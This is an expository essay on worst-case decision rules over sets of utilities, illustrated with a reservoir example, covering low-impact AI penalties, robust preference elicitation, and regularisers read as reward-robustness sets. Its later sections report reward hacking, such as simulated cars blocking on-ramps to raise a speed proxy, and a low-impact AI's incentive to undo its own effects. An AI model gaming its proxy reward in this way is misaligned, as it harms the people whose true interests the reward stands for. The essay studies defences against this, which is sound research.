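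Armstrong notes that under each of the normalisations in the post, people can sometimes gain by reporting a false utility. With range normalisation, for example, a fisher who cares about three outcomes could gain by claiming to care only about the one in dispute. The people affected therefore have a stake in who sets the scale, as well as in whose utilities are on the list.

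## Protecting against the worst utility in the class

A coarse model will usually have a different error for each utility, even after the list of utilities and their scales are settled. An integral probability metric measures only the largest of these errors. The argument for judging a model by this number alone has four premises.

1. The right utility is in the class or, where people disagree, every utility with a claim to be respected is in it.
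2. Nobody can defend a particular set of weights over the class.
3. The scale of the class makes errors for different utilities comparable.
4. A guarantee that holds whichever utility is right is worth its cost.

If all four are true, the water authority should prefer the coarse model whose largest error is smallest.

### Testing the premises

Any class is somebody's guess about what might matter, so it could easily leave out the right utility. A near miss does little harm. Suppose the right utility $u$ never differs from some member $f$ of the class by more than $\delta$. Then

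$$\left| \mathbb{E}_P[u] - \mathbb{E}_Q[u] \right| \le d_F(P,Q) + 2\delta,$$

because $u - f$ stays between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so its expected value can't change by more than $2\delta$. Leaving out a whole kind of value is much worse. The irrigator's and the builder's utilities alone protect only straight lines in the water level, and the closest of these is still 0.5 away from the fisher's utility at some levels. The bound on the fisher's error is then $0 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is useless, since no error can exceed 1 for a utility that runs from 0 to 1.

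One objection to the premise about weights is that people usually know something about which utilities are likely. If the engineer has heard that the government will almost certainly choose irrigation, it seems wasteful to protect the fisher's utility as strictly as the irrigator's. One can reply that "almost certainly" might mean 90% or 99.9%, and that the weights don't help if the choice between two models changes within that range. This reply is stronger when the utilities belong to different people, because they then disagree about the weights themselves, and the worst-case bound holds for every weighted average they might settle on.

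But refusing to assign weights doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because someone who can't say whether a utility deserves a weight of 1% or 5% still has to decide whether to include it in the class. A utility just inside the class can determine the distance on its own, while one just outside has no influence. People may find it easier to agree on whether to include a utility than on its weight, but if the evidence comes in degrees, a yes-or-no decision discards much of it.

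If one model has a smaller error than another for every utility, it is better on any scale, so comparability matters only when each model is better for some utilities. This is true of the two reservoir models from the previous section, since $Q$ is exact for the irrigator and the builder and $Q'$ is exact for the fisher. The authority could avoid comparing people's units by asking each person for the largest error they would tolerate, and accepting any model that meets all the tolerances. This amounts to normalising each utility by dividing it by its owner's tolerance. People can state their tolerances in units they understand, but everyone has a reason to ask for a stricter tolerance than they need.

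Protecting against the worst utility can mean accepting a larger average error. Suppose there are ten equally likely utilities and two models. The first model has an error of 0.10 for all ten, and the second has an error of 0.01 for nine of them and 0.12 for the tenth. The first model has the smaller maximum error, but the second has an average error of only 0.021. If the ten utilities are hypotheses about one right utility, the first model looks like a poor choice. It is easier to defend if the utilities belong to ten people and an error above 0.10 would make any of them lose their home.

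The argument for protecting against the worst utility in the class is most convincing when people disagree about the utility, the class includes all of their utilities, and errors could do serious harm. It is weaker when one person is unsure which utility is right but has some idea how likely each candidate is.

### Choosing a model, choosing an act and avoiding regret

Two better-known rules use the worst case to choose between acts rather than models. *Maximin* selects the act whose lowest expected utility over the class is highest. *Minimax regret* selects the act whose largest regret over the class is smallest, where an act's regret for a given utility is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best available act.

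The two rules can disagree even in a very small problem:

| | Value under $u_1$ | Value under $u_2$ | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Act B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Maximin selects B because B guarantees 1. Minimax regret selects A because A's largest possible regret is 1, while B's is 9.

Adding 2 to every value of $u_2$ leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but the values of A become 10 and 2, those of B become 1 and 3, and maximin switches to A. Any constant above 1 has this effect. The regrets stay the same because the constant raises the best act and the chosen act equally, and the error of a coarse model stays the same too. However, multiplying the original $u_2$ by 10 raises the largest regret of A to 10, and minimax regret switches to B. So all three rules need a common scale, but only maximin also needs a common zero.

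A common zero can make sense when the utilities belong to people. If 0 means losing one's livelihood for both the irrigator and the fisher, maximin reflects concern for whoever expects to do worse. Rival hypotheses about a single right utility rarely share a zero, so a maximin choice between them may depend only on a convention.

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Suppose we add a third act, C, with values of 0 and 10 on the original scales. The largest regrets are now 10 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, so adding C changes the choice from A to B, even though C itself is not chosen.

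These difficulties don't carry over to the worst-case choice of a model. As explained in the previous section, a model with small errors for every utility is useful to an authority whether it averages over the utilities or uses maximin. The same is true if it uses minimax regret. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every utility and every act, the authority's largest regret is within $4\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible, because each regret is the difference between two expected values and either could be off by $\varepsilon$. People who think maximin is too pessimistic a decision rule can therefore still want a model that is accurate for every utility in the class.

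### Penalising an AI for changing what anyone might value

The same formula appears in AI safety, where it measures the effect of an action. Suppose somebody asks a very capable AI system to cure a patient's cancer. It might do great damage on the way, and its designers may be unable to list everything it should leave alone. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose to penalise the AI for having a large impact of any kind. It would maximise

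$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the utility function for its task, $R$ measures its impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They want $u$ to have an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach, so that the AI gains little by accepting a large penalty. $R$ has no upper bound.

They measure impact against a world in which the AI was never switched on. They imagine that the activation signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. Both are possible, so one can compare the probabilities of later events given $X$ with their probabilities given $\neg X$.

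One of their measures uses millions or billions of variables to describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all the variables form a cell, and $R$ is the largest change in the probability of any one cell. $R$ is also an integral probability metric, and its class has one utility for each cell, equal to 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere.

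Despite its size, this class can protect very little. Suppose the future would fall in one of a million equally likely cells without the AI, and in one of a million other equally likely cells with it. No cell's probability changes by more than one in a million, so $R$ is one in a million, even though someone who valued only the original cells would lose everything. That person's utility is the sum of a million members of the class, and the bound on it is a million times weaker than the bound on each member. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

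Another of their measures names the utilities directly. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a large set of utility functions and $\mathcal{F}$ a large set of facts compatible with both $X$ and $\neg X$. Then

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\, S \subset \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S \cup X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S \cup \neg X) \right|.$$

For a fixed set of facts $S$, this is the integral probability metric for the class $\mathcal{U}$ between the distributions over futures with and without the AI. Maximising over $S$ finds the circumstances in which the two differ most. $R$ measures a change in the world, whereas the distances in earlier sections measured an error, because neither distribution here is a coarse model's prediction of the other.

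The facts reveal effects that would otherwise cancel. Suppose an AI that runs the dam raises the water by one level in wet years and lowers it by one level in dry years, and wet and dry years are equally common. The irrigator's expected utility doesn't change overall, but it changes by 1 once $S$ includes the fact that the year is wet.

$\mathcal{U}$ must exclude utilities that depend directly on whether the AI is on, since no behaviour could keep $R$ small for those. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, might select the rest.

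The premise about weights seems the easiest of the four to accept here, because the designers want to protect values they haven't thought of and so can't weigh. A serious drawback is that the formula takes an absolute value, so a large benefit counts as much as a large harm. A general cure for cancer would change the expected value of many human utilities, so the penalty would discourage it. The paper therefore also explores ways to allow specific effects that people want. Another drawback is that the penalty depends only on the largest change, so once the AI has changed one utility's expected value by 5, it can change all the others by up to 5 without increasing the penalty.

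Several later measures, reviewed in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), replace the maximum with a sum or an average. Attainable utility adds up the changes in how well the agent could pursue each of a list of goals. Relative reachability averages the agent's loss of ability to reach each possible state of the world. Unlike the maximum, a sum counts every change. However, it treats a change of 5 in one goal the same as a change of 0.05 in each of a hundred equally weighted goals, so it gives up the separate limit for each goal. Both measures also concern what the agent could achieve, which may differ from how other people would fare.

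Choosing a baseline remains difficult whichever distance is used. Naiff and Goel point out that if the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to undo any effects it has already had. This could do serious harm if people have since made plans that rely on those effects.

### Narrowing the class by asking questions

Operations researchers apply maximin when they know a person's utility function only in part, which they call *preference robust optimisation*. Armbruster and Delage developed the approach in *Decision making under uncertainty when preference information is incomplete* (2015). The usual alternative is to ask the person to choose between lotteries and fit a single utility function to the answers. According to Liu, Chen and Xu's *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021), Armbruster and Delage objected that the answers often don't determine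 a single function, and that relying on one is risky when similar ones are also plausible. Armbruster and Delage's method instead considers every utility function that fits the answers and has general traits such as risk aversion, then picks the act with the highest worst-case expected utility.

Hu and Mehrotra (2015) work with increasing, concave utilities on a bounded interval, scaled from 0 to 1. Their constraints can express both choices between lotteries and *certainty equivalents*, the sure amounts a person considers as good as a given lottery. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) traces the general idea back to Maccheroni, who established when a person's preferences take this worst-case form. The set can also describe a group, since the ambiguity may come from several stakeholders who fail to reach a consensus, as Wu and Xu (2022) note in *Preference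 Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*.

In the reservoir example, suppose the authority no longer knows that the irrigator's utility is a straight line, only that more water is never worse. It sets the utility of an empty reservoir to 0 and that of a full one to 1, which also fixes the zero that maximin needs. The unknowns are $x$, the utility of level 1, and $y$, the utility of level 2, with $0 \le x \le y \le 1$.

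The authority is choosing between two gate settings. The steady one leads to level 1 or level 2 with equal probability, so its expected utility is $0.5x + 0.5y$. The risky one leads to a full reservoir with probability 0.6 and otherwise an empty one, so its expected utility is 0.6 whatever $x$ and $y$ are. The authority asks the irrigator two questions:

- Would you prefer level 1 for certain, or an even chance of full or empty? The irrigator prefers level 1, so $x \ge 0.5$.
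- Would you prefer level 2 for certain, or an 80% chance of full and otherwise empty? The irrigator prefers level 2, so $y \ge 0.8$.

The table shows how each answer affects the maximin choice. The last column gives the largest error, over the remaining utilities, of the coarse model $Q$ from the first section for its original gate setting.

| Answers so far | Steady setting, worst case | Risky setting | Largest model error |
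|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| First | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The first answer reduces the model's largest error but doesn't change the decision. The second changes the decision but leaves the largest error at 0.05, because it doesn't rule out the utility $(0, 0.5, 1, 1)$. The best questions for choosing a gate setting may therefore be poor questions for checking a model.

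Linear programming easily finds the worst utility here. Expected utility is linear in $x$ and $y$, and each answer adds a linear inequality, so the minimum lies at a corner of the remaining region. Wu and Xu do the same for piecewise-linear utilities, using a ball around a guessed utility, which the next section explains.

### How many questions it takes

When the decision maker has answered only a few questions, the set of possible utilities stays large, and maximin can lead to very cautious choices. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, try to shrink the set faster while assuming only that the utility never decreases. They approximate the utility with line segments and ask the decision maker to choose between a sure outcome and a two-outcome lottery. They select each question so that either answer cuts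 the set near its centre and roughly across its longest direction.

An approximation made of straight pieces can rank lotteries differently from the true utility. In one of their examples, this caused two truthful answers to remove the approximation to the true utility from the set. They fix this by adding the outcomes in each question to the points where the pieces join, so that the approximation agrees with the true utility at those outcomes.

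They then simulated a person with a known S-shaped utility, scaled from 0 to 1:

| Questions | Error of the central estimate | Widest remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.592 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.293 |

The central estimate is the utility at the centre of the set, and its error is its largest difference from the true utility at the points where the pieces join. The widest range is the largest gap between the highest and lowest utilities that the set still allows for a single outcome. After 50 questions, the error was 0.056 but the widest range was 0.424, and a worst-case rule has to account for that whole range. Even after 100 questions, more than most real people would answer, the widest range was 0.293.

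Zhang and colleagues therefore also reduce the caution directly, by pulling the set towards the central estimate. In one scheme, they choose how many pieces of the utility can vary and hold the others at the estimate. In the other, they narrow the pieces' ranges by different proportions, using a setting $\gamma$ that restores the full worst case at $\gamma = 1$. With nine pieces and $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights on the ranges fall from 1 for the piece that matters most to the worst case to about 0.33 for the piece that matters least.

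The second scheme was tested on portfolios of ten financial indices, with monthly data from 2015 to 2019 and 50 questions. For two S-shaped utilities, the investor's wealth stayed close to the wealth from a portfolio chosen with the true utility, at every $\gamma$ tested. For a concave utility, it stayed relatively close at $\gamma = 0.1$ and $0.5$ but differed noticeably under the full worst case. Capping the portfolio's variance reduced the gap.

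This is some evidence that full caution can be unnecessary, but the smaller set no longer supports the same guarantee because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, either scheme may exclude the true utility. In effect, the schemes depend on a good central estimate rather than on the class containing the right utility, and such an estimate was available in these simulations.

The cuts also assume that people maximise expected utility and answer without mistakes. If the irrigator exaggerates small probabilities, an honest answer could eliminate the right utility. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) therefore extends the method to prospect theory, a descriptive theory in which people distort probabilities. The set then contains pairs of a value function and a distortion function. Zhang and colleagues leave mistaken answers to future work.

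### When a worst-case plan changes halfway

Maximin can also lead someone to abandon their own plan. Liu and colleagues show that this can happen when a decision has several stages and the unknown utility doesn't depend on what has happened so far. Suppose the first season has a value of 4 under $u_1$ and 0 under $u_2$, whatever the authority does. In the second season it can choose act D, with values of 0 under $u_1$ and 4 under $u_2$, or act E, with a value of 1 under both. Over both seasons, D gives 4 under either utility, while E gives 5 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$, so the authority plans to choose D. When the second season arrives and it considers only the value remaining, D guarantees 0 and E guarantees 1, so it switches to E.

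The first season's values act like constants added to the two utilities. They can change a maximin choice but not a comparison of regrets, so minimax regret selects D at both times.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, maximin plans become consistent if the utility can depend on the history up to each stage, so the worst utility can differ between stages. The authority can then work backwards from the last stage. In the example, it would plan on E from the start. This is reasonable if its values might change between seasons. But if one utility is right throughout, the authority has reduced its guaranteed total from 4 to 1 to stay consistent.

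### Keeping several policies ready

Sometimes the right utility becomes known just before an authority must act. If the authority has prepared both A and B, it can then choose A under $u_1$ and B under $u_2$ and have no regret either way, so the problem becomes deciding what to prepare.

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the situation, with a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1. Let $\psi^i$ list the discounted average amount of each feature that policy $i$ produces. The value of the policy is then $w \cdot \psi^i$, and the aim is to find a set of $n$ policies that achieves

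$$\max_{\psi^1, \dots, \psi^n} \; \min_{\|w\| \le 1} \; \max_{i} \; w \cdot \psi^i.$$

The innermost maximum is there because the agent sees the reward before it picks a policy from the set.

With only one policy, the worst reward points in the opposite direction to $\psi$, and the value is minus the length of $\psi$. The best single policy is therefore the one with the shortest $\psi$. If the features record which state the agent is in, this policy spreads the agent's time over the states as evenly as possible.

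To build a larger set, Zahavy and colleagues start with a policy trained on a random reward. They find the worst reward for the current set, train a new policy on that reward, add it to the set and repeat. They prove that the worst-case value rises with every addition, and that when the process stops, adding any one policy would not raise it. In a small grid world, they also measured average performance on 500 random rewards, although the method wasn't designed to improve average performance. The method reached an average value of 0.1 with 4 policies, while two simpler ways of choosing training rewards needed 7 and 9.

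The worst-case score is seriously limited by maximin's sensitivity to constants. When the entries of every $\psi$ are nonnegative and add up to 1, every policy has the value $-1/\sqrt{d}$ under a reward that gives each feature a weight of $-1/\sqrt{d}$. Zahavy and colleagues prove that no set of policies can guarantee more than this, and their algorithm reached the limit in the grid world. But under that reward, the agent's choice of which policies to prepare makes no difference. With two features, a single policy that divides its time equally between them reaches the limit. If only the first feature turns out to matter, that policy earns half of what an agent could get by spending all its time on that feature.

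*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) restates the algorithm with the more demanding aim of finding policies that let an agent act optimally under any reward of this form. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) continues the search for a good set of behaviours to combine. An agent that is optimal under every reward has no regret under any of them, and adding a constant to a reward doesn't change that.

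## Reading a penalty on departure as a set of possible utilities

The methods so far start with a set of utilities and then find the model or act that does best in the worst case. Engineers often start instead with one guess at the right utility, which they don't fully trust, and a reference distribution that they do trust, such as a record of how experienced operators have set the gates. They maximise the expected value of the guess minus a penalty for departing from the reference. This is also a worst-case rule, and we can work out from the penalty which utilities it protects.

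### From a set to a penalty

Let $\pi_0$ be the reference distribution over actions, $\pi$ the distribution the authority chooses, and $g$ the guess. Suppose the right utility could be

$$u = g - \varepsilon\big(f - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\big)$$

for any member $f$ of a class $F$, where $\varepsilon$ says how far off the guess might be. Subtracting the average of $f$ gives every candidate the same expected value as the guess under the reference. The guess is therefore right on average about familiar behaviour, and can be wrong about anything else.

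Taking expected values under $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \varepsilon\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\big).$$

The worst candidate is the one that makes the last bracket largest. If $F$ contains the negative of each of its members, the largest value is the integral probability metric for $F$, so

$$\min_u \mathbb{E}_\pi[u] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \varepsilon\, d_F(\pi, \pi_0).$$

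The low-impact AI of the previous section maximises its task utility minus a multiple of such a distance, measured from a world where it was never switched on. By this equation, it acts as if the correct utility might differ from its task utility by that multiple of any utility in the class.

### Scores that can favour a mixture

The equation is one case of a more general correspondence. Suppose a score assigns a number to each distribution over actions, never drops suddenly at a limit, and is *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two distributions scores at least the corresponding average of their scores. Such a score is called an *infrafunction*. If the actions form a compact metric space (any finite set will do), exactly one closed, convex, upper-complete set of continuous utilities makes the score of $\pi$ equal to the lowest expected value under $\pi$ of any utility in the set. *Upper-complete*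 means that along with each utility, the set contains every continuous utility that is at least as high everywhere. Including these utilities never changes the minimum, but without this requirement many different sets would give the same score.

The set corresponding to a score contains every utility whose expected value is at least the score for every distribution. We can picture the score as a hill above the space of distributions. The expected value of a single utility is a flat sheet, because it is linear in the probabilities, and the set contains all the sheets that lie on or above the hill. Since the hill is concave, a sheet in the set can pass as close as we like above any point on it, so the score of each distribution is the infimum of its expected values over the set.

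Under a concave score, unlike an ordinary utility, a mixture of actions can be better than the best action in it, because mixing spreads the risk that the guess is badly wrong about one action. This interests people who worry about AI systems that can rewrite themselves, since a system that maximises a concave score may have a reason to keep any randomness its designers gave it, while one that maximises an ordinary utility has none.

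In the previous section, the authority planned act D but switched to act E in the second season. The same framework can prevent this switch by crediting each utility with what it has already received. With credits of 4 and 0, D still guarantees 4 and E still guarantees 1, so the authority keeps to D. But full consistency also requires crediting each utility with what it would have received in circumstances that never came about. If the plan would have served the irrigator well in a wet year, then in a dry year the authority should lean towards the fisher. The irrigator might reasonably object, having received nothing from a wet year that didn't happen.

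### Three limits on how wrong the guess can be

A useful family of sets limits the typical size of the guess's error under the reference. For a number $p$ between 1 and infinity, let the set contain every utility $u$ with

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}|u - g|^p\big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon.$$

This is called an $L^p$ ball around the guess. Write $L = \pi/\pi_0$ for the density ratio, which says how many times more likely the authority makes each action than the reference does. The worst case over the ball is

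$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \varepsilon\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[L^q]\big)^{1/q}, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

This follows from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of two such norms. The distribution with the best worst case is proportional to $\pi_0 \cdot \max(g - b, 0)^{p-1}$ for some threshold $b$.

The threshold $b$ is the level at which lowering every higher value of the guess to $b$ uses up the whole allowance $\varepsilon$. The flattened guess is in the set, and no distribution has an expected utility above $b$ under it. The distribution in the formula guarantees exactly $b$, so no other distribution can guarantee more.

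Suppose the operators have used ten gate settings equally often, and the authority's guess assigns these settings the values 1 to 10. Each row of the table uses a value of $\varepsilon$ that makes the best guarantee 7.5.

| What is limited | $\varepsilon$ | Chance of settings 8, 9 and 10 | Guarantee if the authority always picks 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error ($p = 1$) | 0.45 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 5.5 |
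| Root-mean-square error ($p = 2$) | 0.94 | 0.11, 0.33, 0.56 | 7.0 |
| Largest error ($p = \infty$) | 2.5 | 0, 0, 1 | 7.5 |

The first row is *quantilisation*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. An authority that quantilises samples only from the top fraction of the reference distribution, as ranked by the guess (here the top 30%). An average error of 0.45 over ten settings allows an error of 4.5 at a single setting. If that setting is the tenth, an authority that always picks it gets 5.5. One that quantilises picks it a third of the time, so its expected value falls by only 1.5, from 9 to 7.5.

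With $p = 2$, a large error uses up more of the allowance than several small ones with the same total, so the authority is less exposed to a single large error and can favour the best-looking settings more. The density rises linearly above the threshold of 7.5, so settings 8, 9 and 10, which exceed it by 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, have probabilities in those proportions.

With $p = \infty$, the guess is never wrong by more than 2.5 at any setting the operators have used, so concentrating on one setting adds no risk, and the authority maximises the guess among those settings. None of the three sets limits the error at a setting the operators have never used, so all three rules avoid such settings, including any that would be much better.

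### The chi-squared penalty and its relatives

Variance normalisation, defended earlier as a way of giving theories equal say, leads to another familiar penalty. Let $F$ contain every utility with a standard deviation of at most 1 under the reference. Subtracting a constant changes neither the standard deviation nor the error, so we can take $f$ to average 0 under $\pi_0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Lf] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(L-1)f] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(L-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f^2]} \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

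The first step changes which distribution we average over, the second uses the zero average of $f$, and the third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The quantity $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(L-1)^2]$ is the *chi-squared divergence*. A rescaled copy of $L - 1$ reaches the bound, so the distance for this class is exactly the square root of the divergence.

The result applies to outcomes as well as actions. For the reservoir, with the coarse model's prediction $Q$ as the reference and the true distribution $P$ as the departure, the divergence is 0.27 and the bound, its square root, is about 0.52. The utility that reaches this bound is proportional to $(0, -0.2, 1, -0.5)$. It is similar to the fisher's utility, for which the error divided by the standard deviation was 0.50.

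This penalty differs slightly from the one for the $L^2$ ball, which is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$. The ball also allows the guess to be wrong about the average value of the reference, so the penalty is $\varepsilon$ even for an authority that never departs from the reference.

People who train language models from human feedback usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the set of rewards that this penalty protects. For a single decision and a penalty of $\tau$ times the divergence, the set contains every utility $u$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp((g - u)/\tau)] \le 1$. Because of the exponential, this constraint sharply limits how far $g$ can overestimate $u$ but hardly restricts underestimates.

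The sets differ most over rare actions. The table shows, for each set, how much the guess can overestimate an action that the reference takes one time in a million, when the strength of each penalty ($\varepsilon$ or $\tau$) is 1.

| Penalty | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|
| Largest density ratio (quantilisation) | 1,000,000 |
| Square root of chi-squared | about 1,000 |
| KL divergence | about 13.8 |
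| None, on the support of the reference | 1 |

Someone who uses the KL penalty therefore treats the guess as fairly reliable even for very unusual actions. That would be odd if the guess was fitted to data on ordinary actions.

The idea that a penalty is equivalent to a worst case over a set of possibilities has several sources in reinforcement learning. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved it for any concave objective on the distribution of states and actions that an agent visits, and showed that the resulting policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, start from the set and look for an equivalent penalty, because worst-case problems are slow to solve and penalised ones are about as fast as ordinary ones. *State Entropy Regularization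 for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three penalties that all reward some kind of randomness, and shows that each corresponds to a different set of rewards.

### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

Designers of AI systems often train on a *proxy* reward because they can't write down the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies what happens when the proxy is good only for familiar behaviour. In one of its simulations, self-driving cars merge onto a highway, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained on the proxy learn to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast and leaves the cars on the ramp stuck. The paper calls this *reward hacking* because optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does.

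They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the reference. Normalise both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, and call them $g$ and $u$. The mean square of $g - ru$ is then $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$, so a shrunken copy of the true reward lies within $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the proxy. The chi-squared result then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\Big).$$

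Their method maximises the expression in brackets. Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are distributions over both the states a policy reaches and the actions it takes, which matters when decisions come in sequence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly too little insulin at each step stays close to the reference in its actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising departures in actions alone gave a true reward of −74,800, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600, while penalising departures in both states and actions gave −47,600.

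The ball around the proxy also contains rewards that don't have a correlation of $r$ with it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use only those that do. Every such reward has the form $rg + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,h$, where $h$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Since $h$ can't exploit the part of the departure that lies along the proxy, the worst case is

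$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[g]^2}.$$

This is the exact worst case over the set, so it is never below the earlier bound. But both are positive exactly when $\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The newer formula therefore certifies an improvement over the reference only when the older one does, though it gives a more precise bound on how large the improvement or loss could be.

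Liu, Sun and Zheng compared the two methods on five tasks. Two were the traffic and insulin simulations. The third was a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the fourth was a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but gets a bonus for standing in a sprinkler. The fifth used a language model trained on the scores of a small reward model, with the scores of a much larger reward model treated as the true reward. In the table, 0 is the value of the reference policy, and the worst case is taken over all rewards with the chosen correlation.

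| Task | True reward, Laidlaw's method | True reward, max-min | Worst case, Laidlaw's method | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method has the better worst case on all five tasks but the lower true reward on three of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the older method's penalty had been tuned on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have. But Laidlaw and colleagues got a clear improvement over the reference on the pandemic task in their own runs, so the −1.04 may partly reflect how the method was run.

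Part of the gap also comes from estimation. Both methods need the density ratio, which they estimate with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. When Liu, Sun and Zheng trained this network more thoroughly in the older method, that method's worst case improved from −27.5 to −8.8 on the insulin task and from −1.51 to −1.09 on the tomato task. On the tomato task, this made it better than the max-min method. The worst-case figures exclude any behaviour identified as absent from the reference, either by the network or from the sampled runs, and the loss from such behaviour has no limit.

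All ten worst cases in the table are negative. Every reward in the set averages 0 under the reference policy, so following that policy guarantees 0, which is more than any of the trained policies guarantee. An optimal max-min policy would guarantee at least 0, so the training must have stopped well short of it. The result is good evidence that the new method reduces extreme losses, but not that its policies are safe against the whole set.

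A variant did better by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, with unknown nonnegative weights. Over that smaller set of rewards, its worst case was 0.20 on traffic and 0.65 on the pandemic, so it guaranteed an improvement. Liu, Sun and Zheng then recalculated the worst case using the features of the true reward, which has travel time in place of speed in the traffic task and adds political cost in the pandemic task. The variant's figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The general max-min method, which assumes nothing about features, stayed at −0.06 on traffic and −1.11 on the pandemic, so the variant lost its advantage on traffic but was still well ahead on the pandemic task.

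### Whether anyone believes the set

The main objection to this reading is that people often choose the penalty for convenience and then derive the set of utilities from it. Every concave score, however arbitrary, has a corresponding set of utilities, so the existence of a set is no evidence that the penalty is sensible. An engineer can choose the KL divergence because it is easy to compute, without first concluding that the guess overrates one-in-a-million actions by at most $13.8\tau$. The guarantee is valid if the right utility is in the set, but nobody has given a reason to think that it is.

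Liu, Sun and Zheng also tuned the correlation $r$ in these experiments, although it appears to describe a fact about the world. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. On traffic, the max-min policy had a true reward of −750 on the original scale with $r = 0.3$, but −1,034 with $r = 0.5$ and −1,399 with $r = 0.7$, both worse than the reference policy's −1,004.

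Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that most of the sets in use come from a penalty and contain many rewards that rank all policies identically. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two actions, each with a reward anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects the ranking, so they replace each group of equivalent rewards with a single representative. They prove that this leaves the worst case unchanged, under the convention that equivalent rewards give each policy the same total.

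If we drop that convention, the outcome can depend on which representative we choose. With the original square of rewards, the worst case is 0 whatever the agent does. If we subtract the second reward from both, so that the second is always 0, maximin picks the second action. If we instead centre the two rewards around 0, maximin mixes the actions equally. All three sets describe the same possible rankings, so a person's uncertainty about the ranking doesn't determine which set to use.

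One could instead measure how wrong the guess is. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest collecting the true reward for a sample of cases, estimating the correlation and using the lower end of a confidence interval. With 100 independent cases and a sample correlation of 0.5, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. The set would then rest on evidence, but only about behaviour that the reference already includes. This also requires somebody who can say what the true reward is in each case.

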